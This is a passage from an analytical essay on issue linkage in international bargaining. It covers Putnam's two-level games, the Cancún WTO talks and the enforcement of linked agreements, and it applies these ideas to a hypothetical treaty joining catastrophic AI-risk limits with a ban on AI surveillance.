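I would not put much weight on those proportions, since nobody knows which combinations resemble real disputes.

  

The results are also fragile. Both examples depend on gaps of 0.001 or 0.002, and the tie-in made no difference in either when Conconi and Perroni assumed that countries split their gains by the Nash solution. The countries in the model are also identical, and in both examples each gains when all three cooperate on either issue, so none loses heavily from one issue as country B does in the fishing example.

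### Offers that look weak and demands that go too far

Linkage can also fail when a good package exists. The political scientist T. Clifton Morgan argued in 1990 that the usual explanations for failed linkage in international crises were inadequate, and looked instead at the characteristics of the issues and the disputants. Morgan's spatial model measures how far a settlement lies from each side's preferred outcome. In such a model, if two states dispute a border and a naval base but both care mainly about the border, adding the base gives them little to trade.

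An offer to link issues can also change what the other side believes. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) discusses James Morrow's 1992 argument that such an offer may signal weakness as well as a willingness to compromise. For example, a car seller who throws in winter tyres may seem desperate. A buyer who was ready to pay $5,500 might then hold out for $4,700. If the seller has a $5,000 offer from a dealer, the sale falls through, even though the tyres made it a better deal for both sides.

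The belief that others will treat compromise as weakness can sustain itself, because governments that hold it don't offer compromises and so never see an offer prove it wrong. But in a later model, presented in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2013), states make compromise offers even though these lead an adversary to think they would concede more.

Trager's 2010 model also shows the risk of demanding too much. One state threatens another over two issues, and neither knows how much the other cares about each. In the worked example, the threatening state gets 50 if it wins both issues peacefully and 20 if there is a war. Suppose it cares a lot about one issue and would lose only 5 by giving up the other. If it admits this, the other state concedes the important issue, and the threatening state gets 45. If it claims that it would fight for both, it has a 64% chance of winning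 both and a 36% chance of war, for an average of 39.2, which is less than the 45 it could have had for certain.

The same game can describe ordinary talks if failure to agree takes the place of war. The percentages come from the numbers Trager chose, but the reasoning applies to any government tempted to present a secondary aim as essential.

### Complexity, delay and order

The extra bargaining work that Sebenius warns of can grow quickly, because negotiators can trade each issue against every other. Two issues allow one pairwise exchange, five allow ten, and ten allow 45. At the Paris peace talks of 1919, the British delegation alone had 217 members, according to Trager.

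Delay matters most when a deal is already available. Suppose that A and B could sign their fishing agreement today, or spend another year adding an issue that would raise the deal's value from 4 to 5 for A and from 3 to 4 for B. An election or a border incident might end the talks before they sign anything. If the chance of that is above 20%, A does better on average by signing now, and if it is above 25%, so does B.

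A single hard issue can also hold up an entire agreement. In the talks to end the Korean War, the communist governments objected to letting captured soldiers choose whether to go home, because many might have stayed in the South or moved to the West. Trager writes that the disagreement over prisoners played a large role in preventing a settlement for two years, during which the fighting continued.

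A group that tries to cooperate on too many issues may also attract only a few countries. Carraro and Marchiori describe a result by the economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues, who found a trade-off between the size of a group of cooperating countries and the number of issues it covers. Low membership would be a serious drawback for catastrophic-risk limits, which would do little good if a country able to build dangerous systems stayed out.

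Countries can also disagree about which issue to settle first. In the river model, each country can gain by settling its own favoured issue first, so each has a reason to reject the other's agenda. If opening the market would cost A more than the whole farm benefit, A would refuse the farm deal once it had its clean-up, so a promise to discuss farming later is worth nothing to B. If B expects this, it may refuse to settle the river first, and the countries could lose the clean-up because they can't agree on the order.

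### Issues added to wreck a deal

Some governments add an issue because they want the talks to fail. Suppose the fishing agreement would leave A worse off by 1 instead of better off by 4, but A's government has promised its voters an agreement and can't openly walk away. It can demand an end to B's shipyard subsidies, knowing that B will refuse and get the blame when the talks fail.

In the disarmament talks of the early Cold War, each side published plans with wide popular appeal that contained at least one condition the other could not accept. John Spanier and Joseph Nogee, who studied the talks, called such a condition a "joker".

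A demand meant to block a deal is hard to tell from a sincere one. A government that wants the added issue settled should be willing to make concessions in return or accept a narrower version, whereas a government that wants no deal will probably demand more when the other side comes close to agreeing. But a sincere government may also refuse to compromise on what it regards as a matter of principle. The other side may then suspect sabotage and stop looking for a package that both could accept.

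### The Singapore issues at Cancún

In September 2003, ministers from the WTO's 146 members met in Cancún, Mexico, to agree on how to continue the Doha Round, the trade talks that had begun two years earlier. Farm subsidies and tariffs were the largest subject. The European Union, Japan and South Korea also wanted negotiations on four newer subjects: foreign investment, competition policy, openness in government purchasing, and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures). Diplomats called these the Singapore issues, after the 1996 meeting there that set up working groups to study them.

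Many developing countries did not want new rules on these subjects. They feared losing control over foreign investors and doubted they had enough officials to negotiate or apply them. When ministers launched the round, India had insisted that negotiations on the Singapore issues could begin only by "explicit consensus", so any member could block them.

On the last day, the chairman, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, took up the Singapore issues before farming. The European Union offered to drop investment and competition policy. By most accounts, African countries still refused to negotiate on any of the four issues, while South Korea wanted to keep them all. Derbez concluded that there was no consensus and closed the meeting before the final bargaining over farm trade.

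One explanation is that the Singapore issues overloaded the talks. Many poor countries stood to gain little from them and risked real costs, much like B with the shipyard clause. The European Union also waited until the last day to drop any of these issues, which left other governments almost no time to respond.

Another explanation is that the meeting would have failed over farm trade anyway. The United States and the European Union had made a joint farm proposal that Brazil, India, China and other developing countries considered far too weak. Four West African countries wanted an end to cotton subsidies, and the draft text offered them very little. On this view, the talks broke down over the Singapore issues only because Derbez took them up first.

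Some delegates blamed Derbez for that choice and for ending the meeting when they thought there was still room to bargain. Others suspected that some rich countries were content to see the talks fail before anyone pressed them on cotton and other farm subsidies. That suspicion is hard to test, because a government that wanted this outcome would have had reason to hide it.

The Singapore issues may also have been hard to remove because they gave European governments something to show for cutting farm support, which farmers strongly opposed. With several parties, an issue that wins over one can drive away another. Suppose farm reform is worth -2 to Europe, 4 to Brazil and 1 to a group of African countries, while the Singapore issues are worth 3 to Europe, -1 to Brazil and -2 to the African countries. Europe would refuse farm reform alone, and the African countries would refuse the package,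 even though it is worth 3 in total. The African countries would need compensation, and a serious offer on cotton might have provided it for some of them.

Later events give each of the main explanations some support. In the summer of 2004, WTO members dropped investment, competition policy and government purchasing from the Doha Round, kept trade facilitation, and agreed on a framework for further talks. That suggests the Singapore issues had been an obstacle, although the framework also contained new language on farming and cotton. But dropping the three issues did not settle the dispute over farming. A crucial meeting in 2008 broke down over protection for farmers in developing countries, and the round never produced the full package its founders wanted. Ministers concluded a separate agreement on trade facilitation in 2013 without waiting for the rest of the round.

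## How do legislatures, agencies and interest groups change the result?

So far, each country in the examples has had a single set of preferences. But an agreement that benefits a country overall can still fail if the people who would lose from it can block it at home. Country B might gain 3 from a fishing agreement and still reject it because trawler owners dominate the parliamentary committee that has to approve it.

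### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments over a tentative agreement, and each of them also needs approval at home. Approval can require a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, but it can also be informal. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund to cut spending and the country's trade unions refuse to cooperate, approval has failed even though no parliament voted.

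A country's win-set is the set of international deals that would get the approval needed at home. A deal has to be in both sides' win-sets. The people approving it have to choose between that deal and no deal, because any change they make reopens the talks abroad. Those who would lose little if the talks failed are therefore the hardest to win over.

Large win-sets, the ranges of deals that negotiators could get approved at home, are more likely to overlap, but a negotiator who could get almost anything approved is easier to press for concessions. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $6,000 for a car and the seller would accept as little as $5,000. If the buyer's spouse must agree and will accept no price above $5,500, the zone of possible agreement shrinks to between $5,000 and $5,500, which benefits the buyer. If the spouse's limit is $4,800, no sale is possible because the seller won't go that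 low.

American negotiators used this kind of constraint in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would need the support of at least 67 senators. The warning was believable because it was true. President Carter's staff later offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements.

A small win-set also makes a government's promises less reliable. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a government breaks its word because it can't get approval. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused. Governments that expect this will ask for more in return, or won't bother to negotiate. Congress tried to reassure other governments with a 1974 law that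 guaranteed trade agreements a yes-or-no vote.

Disagreement at home can enlarge a win-set. Suppose 45% of legislators would accept only a treaty with a rights clause, 45% would accept only one without it, and 10% would accept either. Either version could pass with 55%, so the negotiator can offer the foreign government whichever it prefers. If 90% insisted on the clause, only a treaty with the clause could pass.

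### Synergistic linkage

An added issue can change what is acceptable at home. Suppose 55 of 100 legislators oppose lifting price controls on oil. Ten of them come from exporting districts and would accept higher petrol prices in return for more foreign orders. No domestic law can produce those orders, but a foreign government can by stimulating its own economy. If the negotiator secures a deal that includes the stimulus, the ten switch sides and the measure passes by 55 to 45.

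Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. The ten legislators want the same things as before, but the international deal gives them an option that domestic politics could not.

Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that other governments were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted the stimulus while privately favouring it, and American officials occasionally asked foreign colleagues to press the United States harder on oil imports.

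The governments carried out almost everything they had promised. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil, so he could have taken the benefits and reneged. Putnam argues that none of the policies would have gone through on the same scale and schedule without the summit, though he admits this is hard to prove. He also thinks foreign pressure would have failed without people inside each government who wanted to give way to it.

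That second condition matters for any attempt to add a surveillance ban to an AI treaty. Foreign pressure might help officials who already want to restrain their own security services, but it would not help where there are no such officials or they have no influence.

### A clause that gains votes in one country and loses approval in the other

Suppose a treaty has 58 of the 67 votes it needs in the US Senate. A clause protecting people from AI surveillance would win over 12 senators who think the treaty ignores human rights and lose 2 who object to outside scrutiny of American intelligence agencies. That makes 68. But in the other country, a security body whose consent is essential would have approved the original treaty and will not approve the clause. (The vote counts are invented, not a forecast for any real Senate.)

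| Version of the treaty | Senate votes (67 needed) | Security body abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty alone | 58 | Yes | Fails in the Senate |
| With the rights clause | 68 | No | Fails abroad |
| With the clause and a concession that costs 1 Senate vote | 67 | Yes | Passes |
| With the clause and a concession that costs 2 Senate votes | 66 | Yes | Fails in the Senate |

The same clause brings the treaty into one win-set and takes it out of the other. It does not destroy an available deal, because the treaty would have failed without it. If the treaty had started with 70 votes, the clause would have added 10 votes it didn't need and caused it to fail.

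With only one vote to spare, the negotiators have little room to compensate the security body. They might do better to look for a different addition that wins nine senators and offends nobody abroad. Putnam advises judging a concession by how much it improves the chance of approval, not by its total value to the country that receives it. A large benefit for states whose senators already support the treaty would win no votes, while a small one for an undecided senator might secure approval.

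The negotiators could also change the approval procedure. Congress has passed trade agreements as ordinary legislation, which needs only a simple majority in each house, so 58 senators would be enough in the Senate. The clause might then be unnecessary, though senators who expected to vote on a treaty could resent the change.

### New issues and new veto points

A veto point is an actor or approval stage that can stop a deal on its own. An added issue can create one by giving a say to someone who had no stake in the original talks.

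Suppose catastrophic-risk limits need the consent of three bodies in one country. If each is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is about 73%. Adding a surveillance ban means the interior ministry, which runs the police databases, must also consent. If it is 70% likely to agree, the chance of approval falls to about 51%.

A new veto point can still be worth accepting if the added issue wins over someone else. Suppose one of the three original bodies had been only 50% likely to approve the limits alone, making the overall chance of approval about 41%. A surveillance ban that raised that body's likelihood of approval to 90% would raise the overall chance to 51%, even though the interior ministry would also have to approve.

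Putnam's account of farm trade talks between the United States and the European Community shows how many approvals one subject can require. Every member government had to agree to a change in Europe's farm policy. Each government needed support at home, and a coalition government might need it from each of its parties. In the United States, most of the big farm organisations would have to agree, at least informally.

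Agencies also tend to take the hardest line on the subject they care about most. In the Law of the Sea talks, the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. If every department could set the national position on its own subject, other countries would almost certainly reject the combined demands, so someone needs the authority to trade one department's aims against another's.

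### Exporters against farmers

In a 2004 article, Davis tested whether linkage can overcome a strong domestic lobby, using American negotiations with Japan and the European Union (EU) over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. This was a hard test because farmers strongly opposed American demands. Japanese farmers drove tractors through central Tokyo in protest, and French farmers ransacked a McDonald's in Paris. Davis found that formally linking farm and industrial issues made farm liberalisation more likely in both places.

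An earlier working paper on the same negotiations, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), analysed 153 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the EU, each over one product or group of products. Davis classed each result as no, minor or major liberalisation, and scored the link between farming and other sectors from 0 to 3. Talks on farming alone scored 0, loosely connected talks on several sectors scored 1, and the Tokyo Round scored 2. The Uruguay Round, with its single undertaking, scored 3, as did legal disputes that covered farm and industrial goods in one complaint.

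The statistical model then estimated how each influence changed the chance of major liberalisation, holding the others, including economic growth and government budgets, at their averages.

| Change | Effect in Japan (percentage points) | Effect in the EU (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From no link to the strongest link | +70 | +41 |
| Ruling that the policy broke trade law | +66 | No clear effect |
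| From no threat of American retaliation to the strongest | +38 | No clear effect |

Linkage was the only one of the three with a clear effect in both places. In Japan, the effect of threats also depended on how secure the ruling Liberal Democratic Party was. When the United States made a specific threat, the estimated chance of major liberalisation was 15% if the party held 40% of lower-house seats and 74% if it held 60%. The effect of linkage did not vary in this way. Davis argues that a broad package made concessions easier to defend to voters, whereas giving in to a threat was politically dangerous for a weak government.

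The package also gave exporters a reason to lobby. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of the world trade body, combined all parts of the Uruguay Round into one draft agreement. Japan's export association immediately endorsed the whole draft and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Exporters could see that they might lose their gains if Japan kept protecting its rice farmers, and Japan eventually ended its ban on rice imports.

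At a meeting of Asian and Pacific countries in 1998, by contrast, the agenda covered many sectors, but each country could choose which ones to liberalise. Japan refused to liberalise fish, and its business groups mostly kept quiet.

In Europe, linkage could weaken farm ministers' power to block a deal. They normally controlled farm policy, but a package that included industry and services gave trade ministers a reason to get involved. But other issues brought in more opponents. The dispute over Europe's ban on American hormone-treated beef was about health as well as trade, so it drew in more departments of the European Commission and a more active European Parliament. The EU kept the ban despite two rulings against it and American sanctions.

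The exporters' behaviour supports Davis's explanation, but the 70-point effect is probably a poor guide to what linkage would do elsewhere. The strongest linkage scores come largely from the Uruguay Round, which supplied roughly 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones, so anything else unusual about that round could look like an effect of linkage. Counting products separately also overstates the sample size, since a single legal dispute in 1988 produced twelve cases. And the score measures the setting of the talks, not whether a particular government actually traded a farm concession for an industrial one.

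After the Second World War, governments combined freer trade with compensation at home and flexible international rules. Mosley and Rosendorff (2024) argue in *A Domestic Political Economy of Package Treaties* that this combination no longer works as well as it once did.

### Why some environmental groups stayed out

Adding an issue that a group cares about does not guarantee that group's support. Since the North American Free Trade Agreement of the early 1990s, American governments have put environmental clauses in trade deals partly to win over environmentalists. Conditions looked favourable because partner countries badly wanted access to the American market, American voters cared more about the environment than foreign voters did, and the later agreements let governments enforce environmental clauses through the same procedures as commercial ones.

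In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee studied the positions of 32 American environmental groups from 2002 to 2023, using their letters and press releases along with news reports. Many groups stayed opposed or unconvinced. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth would not formally endorse the trade agreement with Peru, even though the Bush administration had promised to include seven international environmental agreements in its future trade deals.

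Access to politicians does not explain why interest groups split over these packages. Between 2006 and 2020, the Sierra Club lobbied on an average of 96 bills a year, while Oceana and the Humane Society, which often supported the packages, lobbied on 20 to 50.

Lee argues that groups support a package when they think they can get its promises enforced. Governments often rely on outsiders to report violations, but a group in Washington may have no way of knowing whether loggers in Peru are cutting protected trees. Groups with close ties to international organisations can get that information and find allies abroad to press for action. In Lee's data, these groups were consistently more willing to support the packages, even after controlling for their revenue, campaign donations and access to government, and for the design of the agreement.

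Lee compares two groups that fought illegal logging in the 2010s. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group with extensive ties to the relevant international bodies, was more supportive of trade deals than the Sierra Club. The ties may not fully explain this difference, because a group that prefers working with governments to opposing them might both build such ties and accept more compromises.

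The 12 senators in the treaty example may be just as hard to win. If human rights groups doubt that anyone could check what a foreign police force does with its cameras, they may tell senators that the clause is worthless. If only 8 of the 12 decide to support the treaty and the 2 opponents still withdraw their support, the treaty would have 64 votes and fail in both countries.

Lee's and Davis's accounts are partly compatible. Japanese exporters could expect to notice quickly if foreign markets stayed closed, and they had the money and connections to complain. People who want to protect forests or prevent surveillance of citizens depend on information that governments can hide. An added issue is therefore more likely to build a coalition if its supporters can check for themselves whether the other side has kept its promise.

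### Leaders who force or block linkage

Davis and Lee focus on the groups that react to a package, while Musgrave focuses on the leader who decides which package to offer them. In his model, a president proposes a deal, and Congress and a foreign government can only accept or veto it. This control over the agenda lets the president choose any deal that both would accept, including one that keeps two issues separate.

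In the earlier example of two deadlocked policies, Congress wanted both at 1 and the foreign government wanted both at 0. A president who prefers the middle can propose 0.5 on each. If Congress could write the package, it could push both policies to almost 0.56 and the foreign government would still accept. Congress accepts the president's version because it is still better than the status quo. The president gains from linkage without paying anybody, but only because Congress can't propose its own package.

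Nixon used this power to link Okinawa to textiles, although the State Department and his own economic advisers opposed his demand for export limits. At one stage, Japan's domestic politics prevented Prime Minister Eisaku Sato from delivering what he had promised Nixon, which Putnam cites as involuntary defection.

To avoid a similar link with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had to resist pressure from inside and outside the administration. Musgrave suggests that a leader's independence may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it. A textile lobby that wanted a security threat used on its behalf still needed a president willing to make one.

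This also complicates Davis's account, because if leaders link issues when they expect to win, the packages researchers observe will succeed more often than randomly chosen ones would. But Musgrave's model makes the president's advantage look more clear-cut than it usually is. It assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants and that Congress cannot link issues itself, though it did so with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied Soviet trade terms to emigration.

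### States without competitive legislatures

The evidence from farm and environmental politics comes from Japan, the EU's members and the United States, which all hold competitive elections, so it may not apply to one-party states. Putnam's basic idea can still apply, because the people who must approve a deal need not be elected. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty under the prevailing interpretation of the constitution. In China, a standing committee of the legislature formally ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party leadership makes the decision. The security agencies and the military can press their objections internally.

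A leader who faces few domestic constraints has a larger win-set, which should make agreement easier. It also weakens the leader's bargaining position because, as Putnam notes, an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. But a government that can accept a wide range of limits on AI training may be able to accept almost none on surveillance if the agencies that protect the regime also run its surveillance systems.

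Foreign negotiators may not be able to see that constraint. They can count senators when an American delegation says it lacks the votes, but if a Chinese delegation says its security agencies will refuse, the Americans may think it is bluffing and keep insisting until the talks fail. Even open governments are hard to read, and Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics.

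Linkage can still shift the balance inside such a state. Many scholars of China argue that reformers around Premier Zhu Rongji used the terms of WTO entry in 2001 to push changes on resistant ministries and state companies. That looks much like synergistic linkage, except that officials and firms that wanted foreign trade took the place of voters. Businesses may have less influence there, however. Lee cites a 2009 study of alliance negotiations in which Davis argued that businesses are better placed to influence linkage in democracies.

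A surveillance ban would divide these domestic interests differently than a trade package would. The agencies that would lose from the ban may be able to veto it, and the people under surveillance have little say. An offer of access to advanced chips or foreign markets would be more likely to win allies inside the government, because commerce officials and technology companies would want it and could argue for it in private.

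## Does linking issues make an agreement easier to enforce?

Governments may turn down a package that would benefit them because they expect the other side to break it. In the river example, A opens its market to B's farmers in return for B cleaning up the river. If B takes the market access and leaves the river dirty, A loses 3 instead of gaining 3. A should therefore sign only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to clean up the river.

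No court can force a government to keep most of its international promises, so each side needs a reason to comply year after year. Enforcement linkage, the threat of penalties on another issue, can provide one. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) mentions a case in which the WTO let Ecuador retaliate against the EU's trade policy on bananas by ignoring its intellectual property obligations towards the EU.

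### When a government will keep its word

Suppose a government can gain T once by cheating, after which the other country punishes it every year, at a cost of L a year. The Greek letter δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the government puts on next year compared with this year. The punishment costs it δL next year, δ²L the year after, and so on, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). The government keeps its promise if

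T ≤ δL/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.5, a loss of 3 a year counts as 1.5 next year, 0.75 the year after, and 3 in total over all future years. The government can therefore compare T directly with L.

Now suppose two countries have promised each other to keep tariffs low and limit pollution in a shared lake, and δ is 0.5 for both.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating (T) | Total cost of punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
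| Tariffs alone | 2 | 3 | Holds |
| Lake alone | 3.5 | 3 | Fails |
| Both, linked | 5.5 | 6 | Both hold |
| Both, linked, if cheating on the lake gains 5 | 7 | 6 | Both fail |

When the agreements are linked, a breach of either ends cooperation on both. A government that is going to lose both may as well cheat on both, so its total gain from cheating is 2 + 3.5 = 5.5. The punishment exceeded the gain by 1 in the tariff agreement and fell short by 0.5 in the lake agreement, so the combined punishment exceeds the combined gain by 0.5.

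In the last row, a government would not cheat on the lake alone, because it would gain 5 and lose 6. But it would gain 7 by cheating on both, so the countries lose a tariff agreement that would have lasted on its own. They could avoid this by leaving the lake out. In *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo (2001) concludes from a similar model that rules against linking issues only make governments worse off, because governments that are free to link can choose which issues to include, which a tie-in does not let them do.

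The result also depends on δ, which measures how much governments care about the future. The tariff agreement holds on its own if δ is at least 0.4, and the lake agreement if δ is at least about 0.54. With the original numbers, the linked agreement needs a δ of at least about 0.48. So if δ is 0.5, linking sustains a lake agreement that would fail on its own, but if δ is 0.45, it breaks a tariff agreement that would have held.

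In Limão's version, δ also includes the chance that the relationship will continue. A government that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI within a few years might have a low δ, because it would not expect later punishment to hurt it much.

These calculations assume that the punishment never ends. Limão acknowledges that governments might not carry out such a threat. After a breach, both countries would usually do better to start cooperating again, and a government that expects that has less reason to comply.

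### Moving enforcement power or creating more

Economists first studied this problem in companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. A firm that undercuts its partners in one market may face a price war in every market where they meet, which may deter cheating. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when contact in several markets helps firms collude and when it makes no difference.

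Conconi restates their "irrelevance result" for governments. Linking enforcement doesn't help if the countries are identical, the issues are identical, and the payoff on each issue doesn't depend on what happens on the other. In that case, linkage doubles both the gain from cheating and the loss from being punished. A country that cheated on two agreements like the one on tariffs would gain 4 and lose 6, so those agreements hold whether or not they are linked. With two like the original lake agreement, it would gain 7 and lose 6, so they fail either way.

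Linkage can help when one agreement has more enforcement power than it needs and the other has too little. In the river example, B would gain from ending the clean-up and A would gain from closing its market, so neither promise is self-enforcing. Suppose the payoffs recur every year and any breach ends the whole package. B saves 2 by abandoning the clean-up, then loses the 3 a year that the package was worth to it. A saves 3 by closing its market and also loses 3 a year. If δ is 0.5, B has a clear reason to comply, and A has just enough reason to do so.

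Governments can also cooperate partially on each issue, for example by cutting tariffs part of the way. Limão modelled two countries that set tariffs and taxes on polluting production. Suppose they have already cut tariffs and raised pollution taxes as far as separate threats can enforce. If the two policies do not affect each other, linking the threats makes higher pollution taxes possible only if the countries also allow higher tariffs. Higher tariffs reduce the temptation to cheat on trade, so some of the threat that enforced low tariffs can now help enforce the pollution taxes.

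Limão calls this a reallocation of enforcement. It can make each country better off overall, but both the tariffs and the taxes raise prices for people who buy goods that compete with imports. If these buyers or their representatives have a vote, they may block the link. Limão cites a 1992 experiment by Phillips and Mason in which contact across two markets raised cooperation in one and lowered it in the other.

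Linkage can also create enforcement power that neither agreement had alone. Suppose a country cheats on both promises by raising its tariffs and cutting its pollution tax. The tariffs shelter its factories from imports, so they produce more and pollute more, which makes the tax cut more harmful to the country itself. It therefore gains less from cheating on both than the sum of its gains from cheating on each alone. If this effect reduced the gain of 7 in the last row of the table by 1.5, to 5.5, both agreements would hold.

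Limão finds that this happens only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports don't have too much political influence. A poor country that puts little weight on pollution is unlikely to meet the second condition.

Spagnolo finds a similar effect when gains on one issue can substitute for gains on another. A government that has gained by cheating on one issue may care less about gaining on a second, and losing both at once may hurt it more than the two losses would separately. Spagnolo calls such issues substitutes, whereas Limão calls tariffs and pollution taxes complements. The labels differ mainly because a cheating government in Limão's model raises one of the two policies and cuts the other.

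When cheating on one issue increases the gain from cheating on the other, agreements are harder to enforce whether or not governments link them. Suppose a government gains 2.5 by cheating on either of two issues alone and 6.5 by cheating on both, and loses 3 from each punishment. The punishment is enough to deter cheating on one issue, but a government that cheats on both still gains 0.5 after both punishments.

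Spagnolo's remedy is to put each issue under an independent agency, as many countries do with monetary policy and their central banks. An agency that controls only one issue compares 2.5 with 3 and complies. Linking the issues could make cooperation harder if it meant bringing them back under one office.

### Alliances with buffer states

Buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are or recently were at war, have trouble finding reliable allies. An enemy is likely to invade them, so an ally may have to go to war to keep its promise of help. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, used buffer states as a hard test of whether linkage makes governments keep their promises.

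Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than buffer states in other alliances. They were also invaded and occupied less often, and third parties attacked them less. Poast argues that if linkage makes promises more credible in such difficult conditions, it should do so in nearly any setting.

The evidence from alliances may not support so strong a conclusion, because governments choose which alliances to combine with trade. An ally that already cared about a buffer state's survival might be more willing both to sign a trade clause and to defend the country. The clause would then reflect the ally's existing commitment rather than create it. The same problem affects Poast's separate finding that trade offers help states reach alliance agreements.

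Trade may also work better than other added issues because it gives an ally its own reason to defend a buffer state. An ally that sells goods there loses customers if an enemy occupies the country. A promise by the buffer state to treat its own citizens better might not give the ally such a reason.

### Human-rights conditions in trade agreements

Trade agreements that include human-rights standards are a closer parallel to a surveillance ban. Hafner-Burton (2005), in *Trading Human Rights*, distinguished "hard" standards, which make trade benefits depend on a government's conduct, from "soft" ones, which affirm rights without penalizing violations.

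The study covered 177 states from 1972 to 2002. It scored each state's repression from 1 to 5 each year, using Amnesty International's reports of torture, political killings, imprisonment without charge and similar abuses. Hafner-Burton estimated how belonging to an agreement with hard standards changed a state's score the following year, controlling for its previous repression, level of democracy, income, trade and other influences.

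| Level of repression and change | No agreement with hard standards | At least one such agreement |
|---|---|---|
| At level 5 (worst), stays there | 47% | 40% |
| At level 4, stays there | 46% | 42% |
| At level 4, worsens to 5 | 9% | 7% |
| At level 2, improves to 1 | 11% | 14% |

The differences are small, and most states that improved moved by only one level. Soft standards had no clear effect, and neither did ratifying two major human-rights treaties.

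Two cases show how the penalties worked. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the European Community set aside 22 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for reconstruction. The Rwandan army then massacred refugees while clearing a camp, and the Community withheld the money until the government agreed to prosecute those responsible. Pakistan passed a law against child labour while European officials were considering banning some of its exports, but it was slow to apply the law.

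Zimbabwe, by contrast, gave up the benefits rather than change its conduct. Hafner-Burton also notes that the governments offering such benefits to China and Russia lacked the political will to coerce them.

The main statistical objection is that governments may accept hard standards only if they already expect to meet them. Hafner-Burton considered this and found that repressive states joined such agreements almost as often as others did. In *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, Spilker and Böhmelt (2013) still argued that a government with a poor record would avoid a clause that could make it lose trade, and that its partner would not want to have to choose between imposing sanctions and ignoring abuses.

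Spilker and Böhmelt collected data on 249 trade agreements and 174 countries from 1977 to 2009. Using ordinary statistical methods, they too found less repression among states with hard standards. They then matched each of 1,377 yearly observations of such states with an observation of a state that had none but was similar in trade, democracy and ratification of human-rights treaties. In the matched data, the effect of hard standards almost disappeared.

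This weakens Hafner-Burton's result but doesn't show that the penalties have no effect. The estimate after matching is close to zero, but its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one Spilker and Böhmelt found before matching. Their theory also doesn't easily explain Rwanda, where the government changed course only after losing money. Probably many governments accept standards they already meet, and a few change their conduct under pressure.

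If Spilker and Böhmelt are right, the governments that rely most on AI surveillance would refuse an enforceable ban, and those that signed would have little to change. A penalty could change some governments' behaviour if Hafner-Burton is right. However, 88% of the states with hard standards had a trade agreement with the EU, and the successful cases mostly involved poorer countries that depended on Europe for aid or trade, whereas China is much less dependent on any one partner.

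### What a surveillance ban lacks

If one country breaks a tariff agreement, the other can raise its own tariffs in return, which hurts the country that cheated. A ban on domestic surveillance has no built-in penalty. If A learned that B was tracking its own population, A could hardly punish B by tracking people in A. In the repeated-game condition, L is zero, so B will break the ban if it gains anything by doing so.

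Penalties for breaking the surveillance ban would therefore have to come from another agreement. Suppose a country gains 2 by cheating on catastrophic-risk limits and loses 3 when punished. If the agreements were linked and cheating on the surveillance ban gained it another 0.8, the total gain of 2.8 would still be less than 3, so both agreements would narrowly hold. If cheating on the ban gained it 2, the total gain would be 4, and both agreements would fail. A government that believed surveillance kept it in power would probably gain much more than 2 by cheating on the ban.

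The extra enforcement power that Limão describes would be hard to find here, because it requires a harm that crosses borders. Limão allows that this harm could be psychological, such as the distress people feel about child labour in another country. Voters in democracies might feel the same way about AI surveillance abroad, but they would have to care enough to accept the losses from punishing it year after year. According to Conconi, the economist Josh Ederington found no benefit from linking the enforcement of trade and environmental agreements when the pollution stayed within one country and the punishment was a permanent end to cooperation.

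Other governments might also prefer not to punish a breach. If A responded to B's cameras by abandoning its own catastrophic-risk limits, it would endanger its citizens. Cutting off B's supply of advanced chips would be safer, but A's companies would lose sales and B would have an incentive to buy elsewhere. France kept sending aid to Rwanda while the European Community was withholding money, and its reasons were probably at least as strong as a large chip exporter's would be.

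A penalty can also deter less once a government has used it. If A has already cut off all the chips it can because B broke the surveillance ban, B has less to lose by breaking the catastrophic-risk limits too. A could keep some sanctions in reserve, but that would weaken its threat against breaking the surveillance ban.

Breaches of a surveillance ban may also be hard to detect. Suppose a surveillance ban replaces the lake agreement in the original tariff and lake example, with the same gains and losses, but other countries have only a 50% chance of discovering a breach. A government that secretly broke only the ban would gain 3.5 and face an expected loss of half of 6, or 3, so it would break the ban and keep its tariff promise. To deter this, inspectors would need at least a 58% chance of catching the breach.

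Mistaken accusations are also a danger. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that a country had broken the surveillance ban, they would have about a 40% chance of making at least one such mistake within ten years. Under a strict link, that mistake would suspend the catastrophic-risk limits even if every country had obeyed them.

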